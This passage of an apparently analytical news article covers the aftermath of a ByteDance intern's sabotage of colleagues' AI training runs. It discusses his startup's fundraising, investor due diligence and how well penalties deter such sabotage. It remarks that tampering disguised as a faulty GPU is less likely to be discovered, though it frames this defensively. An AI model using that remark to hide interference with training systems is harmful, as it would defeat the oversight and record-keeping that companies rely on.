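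Investors put in $30 million at a valuation of $200 million, including the new money, which gave them about 15 per cent of the company. If this diluted all the founders equally, Tian's stake fell from 60 per cent to 51 per cent, worth about $100 million on paper, or more than a thousand times the 500,000 yuan the court awarded. His share may be different, because a foreign parent company now seems to be involved and its owners are not public. The valuation is also based on what a few investors paid for a minority stake, and it will fall to nothing if the technology fails.

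The price partly reflects demand for world models, which were among the most sought-after investments of 2026. AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, for $8.2 billion in shares, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion in his company's first round. One Chinese investor joked that valuations start at several hundred million dollars once anyone mentions the term. By that standard $200 million is modest, and Tian's history may have lowered the price. Yuan Zehuan, who led the group at ByteDance, has also left to found a world-model company.

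虎嗅网 reports that one fund Tian liked questioned him about ByteDance throughout their last video call and then declined to invest. Tian says he met few investors in early 2025. His first backer was Meng Xing, a partner at 5Y Capital and a former chief operating officer of the self-driving business at Didi, the ride-hailing company.

When the podcast host asked whether the affair had made him better known, Tian said it had. He said the attention and the best paper award together worked like a "double buff", a video game term for two bonuses at once. He added that he valued what he had learned from the affair more than the publicity.

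The colleagues warn investors about the demo as well as the sabotage, and advise them to speak to people who worked on the projects, look at original records and check where a demonstration model comes from. This is sensible advice even for someone who doubts their account. Tian plans to show his technology at live events before releasing the full model in 2027, and until then investors depend largely on what he tells them. Investors could remove most of that risk at little cost by having an independent engineer choose the inputs and inspect the running program.

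A columnist on 虎嗅网 thinks the affair may hurt Tian more in recruiting than in fundraising. Few people can build such models, many of them know one another, and a researcher with several offers may not want to work for someone accused of wrecking colleagues' experiments. Tian has still found at least ten people willing to join so far. The columnist would give him a second chance if he admits what he did and takes responsibility.

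### What a would-be saboteur might conclude

ByteDance said it sued partly to prevent similar cases. Tian's case alone would probably not deter another intern. By his own account, the court ordered him to return three years of pay and cover some legal costs, and two years after his dismissal he was running a well-funded company.

Most interns should not expect the same result, because few win a best paper award a few months after being dismissed. Without the prize, Tian would have been a graduate student with a withdrawn job offer, a debt of at least 500,000 yuan and a reputation for sabotage among China's AI companies. That is a heavy penalty for someone starting a career, but it was lighter for Tian because investors badly wanted his talent. People that talented often also have the most access to their group's systems.

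Wang's case, by contrast, suggests that someone who damages a company's models can now expect prison if the employer goes to the police and the evidence holds up. Neither condition is certain to be met. A company may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and ByteDance announced nothing about Tian until rumours forced it to.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of discovery. If a saboteur expects only one attack in five to be discovered, the penalty has to be five times as large to deter them as much as it would if discovery were certain. Tampering that looks like a faulty GPU is much less likely to be discovered. A company has no control over sentencing, but it can make discovery more likely by keeping better records, which would also help it prove its losses in court.

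Even a known penalty may not deter people. Prosecutors found messages between Wang and Gao, including one about an acquaintance who had lost his position for running a job on company GPUs. The two men kept using the company's GPUs anyway.
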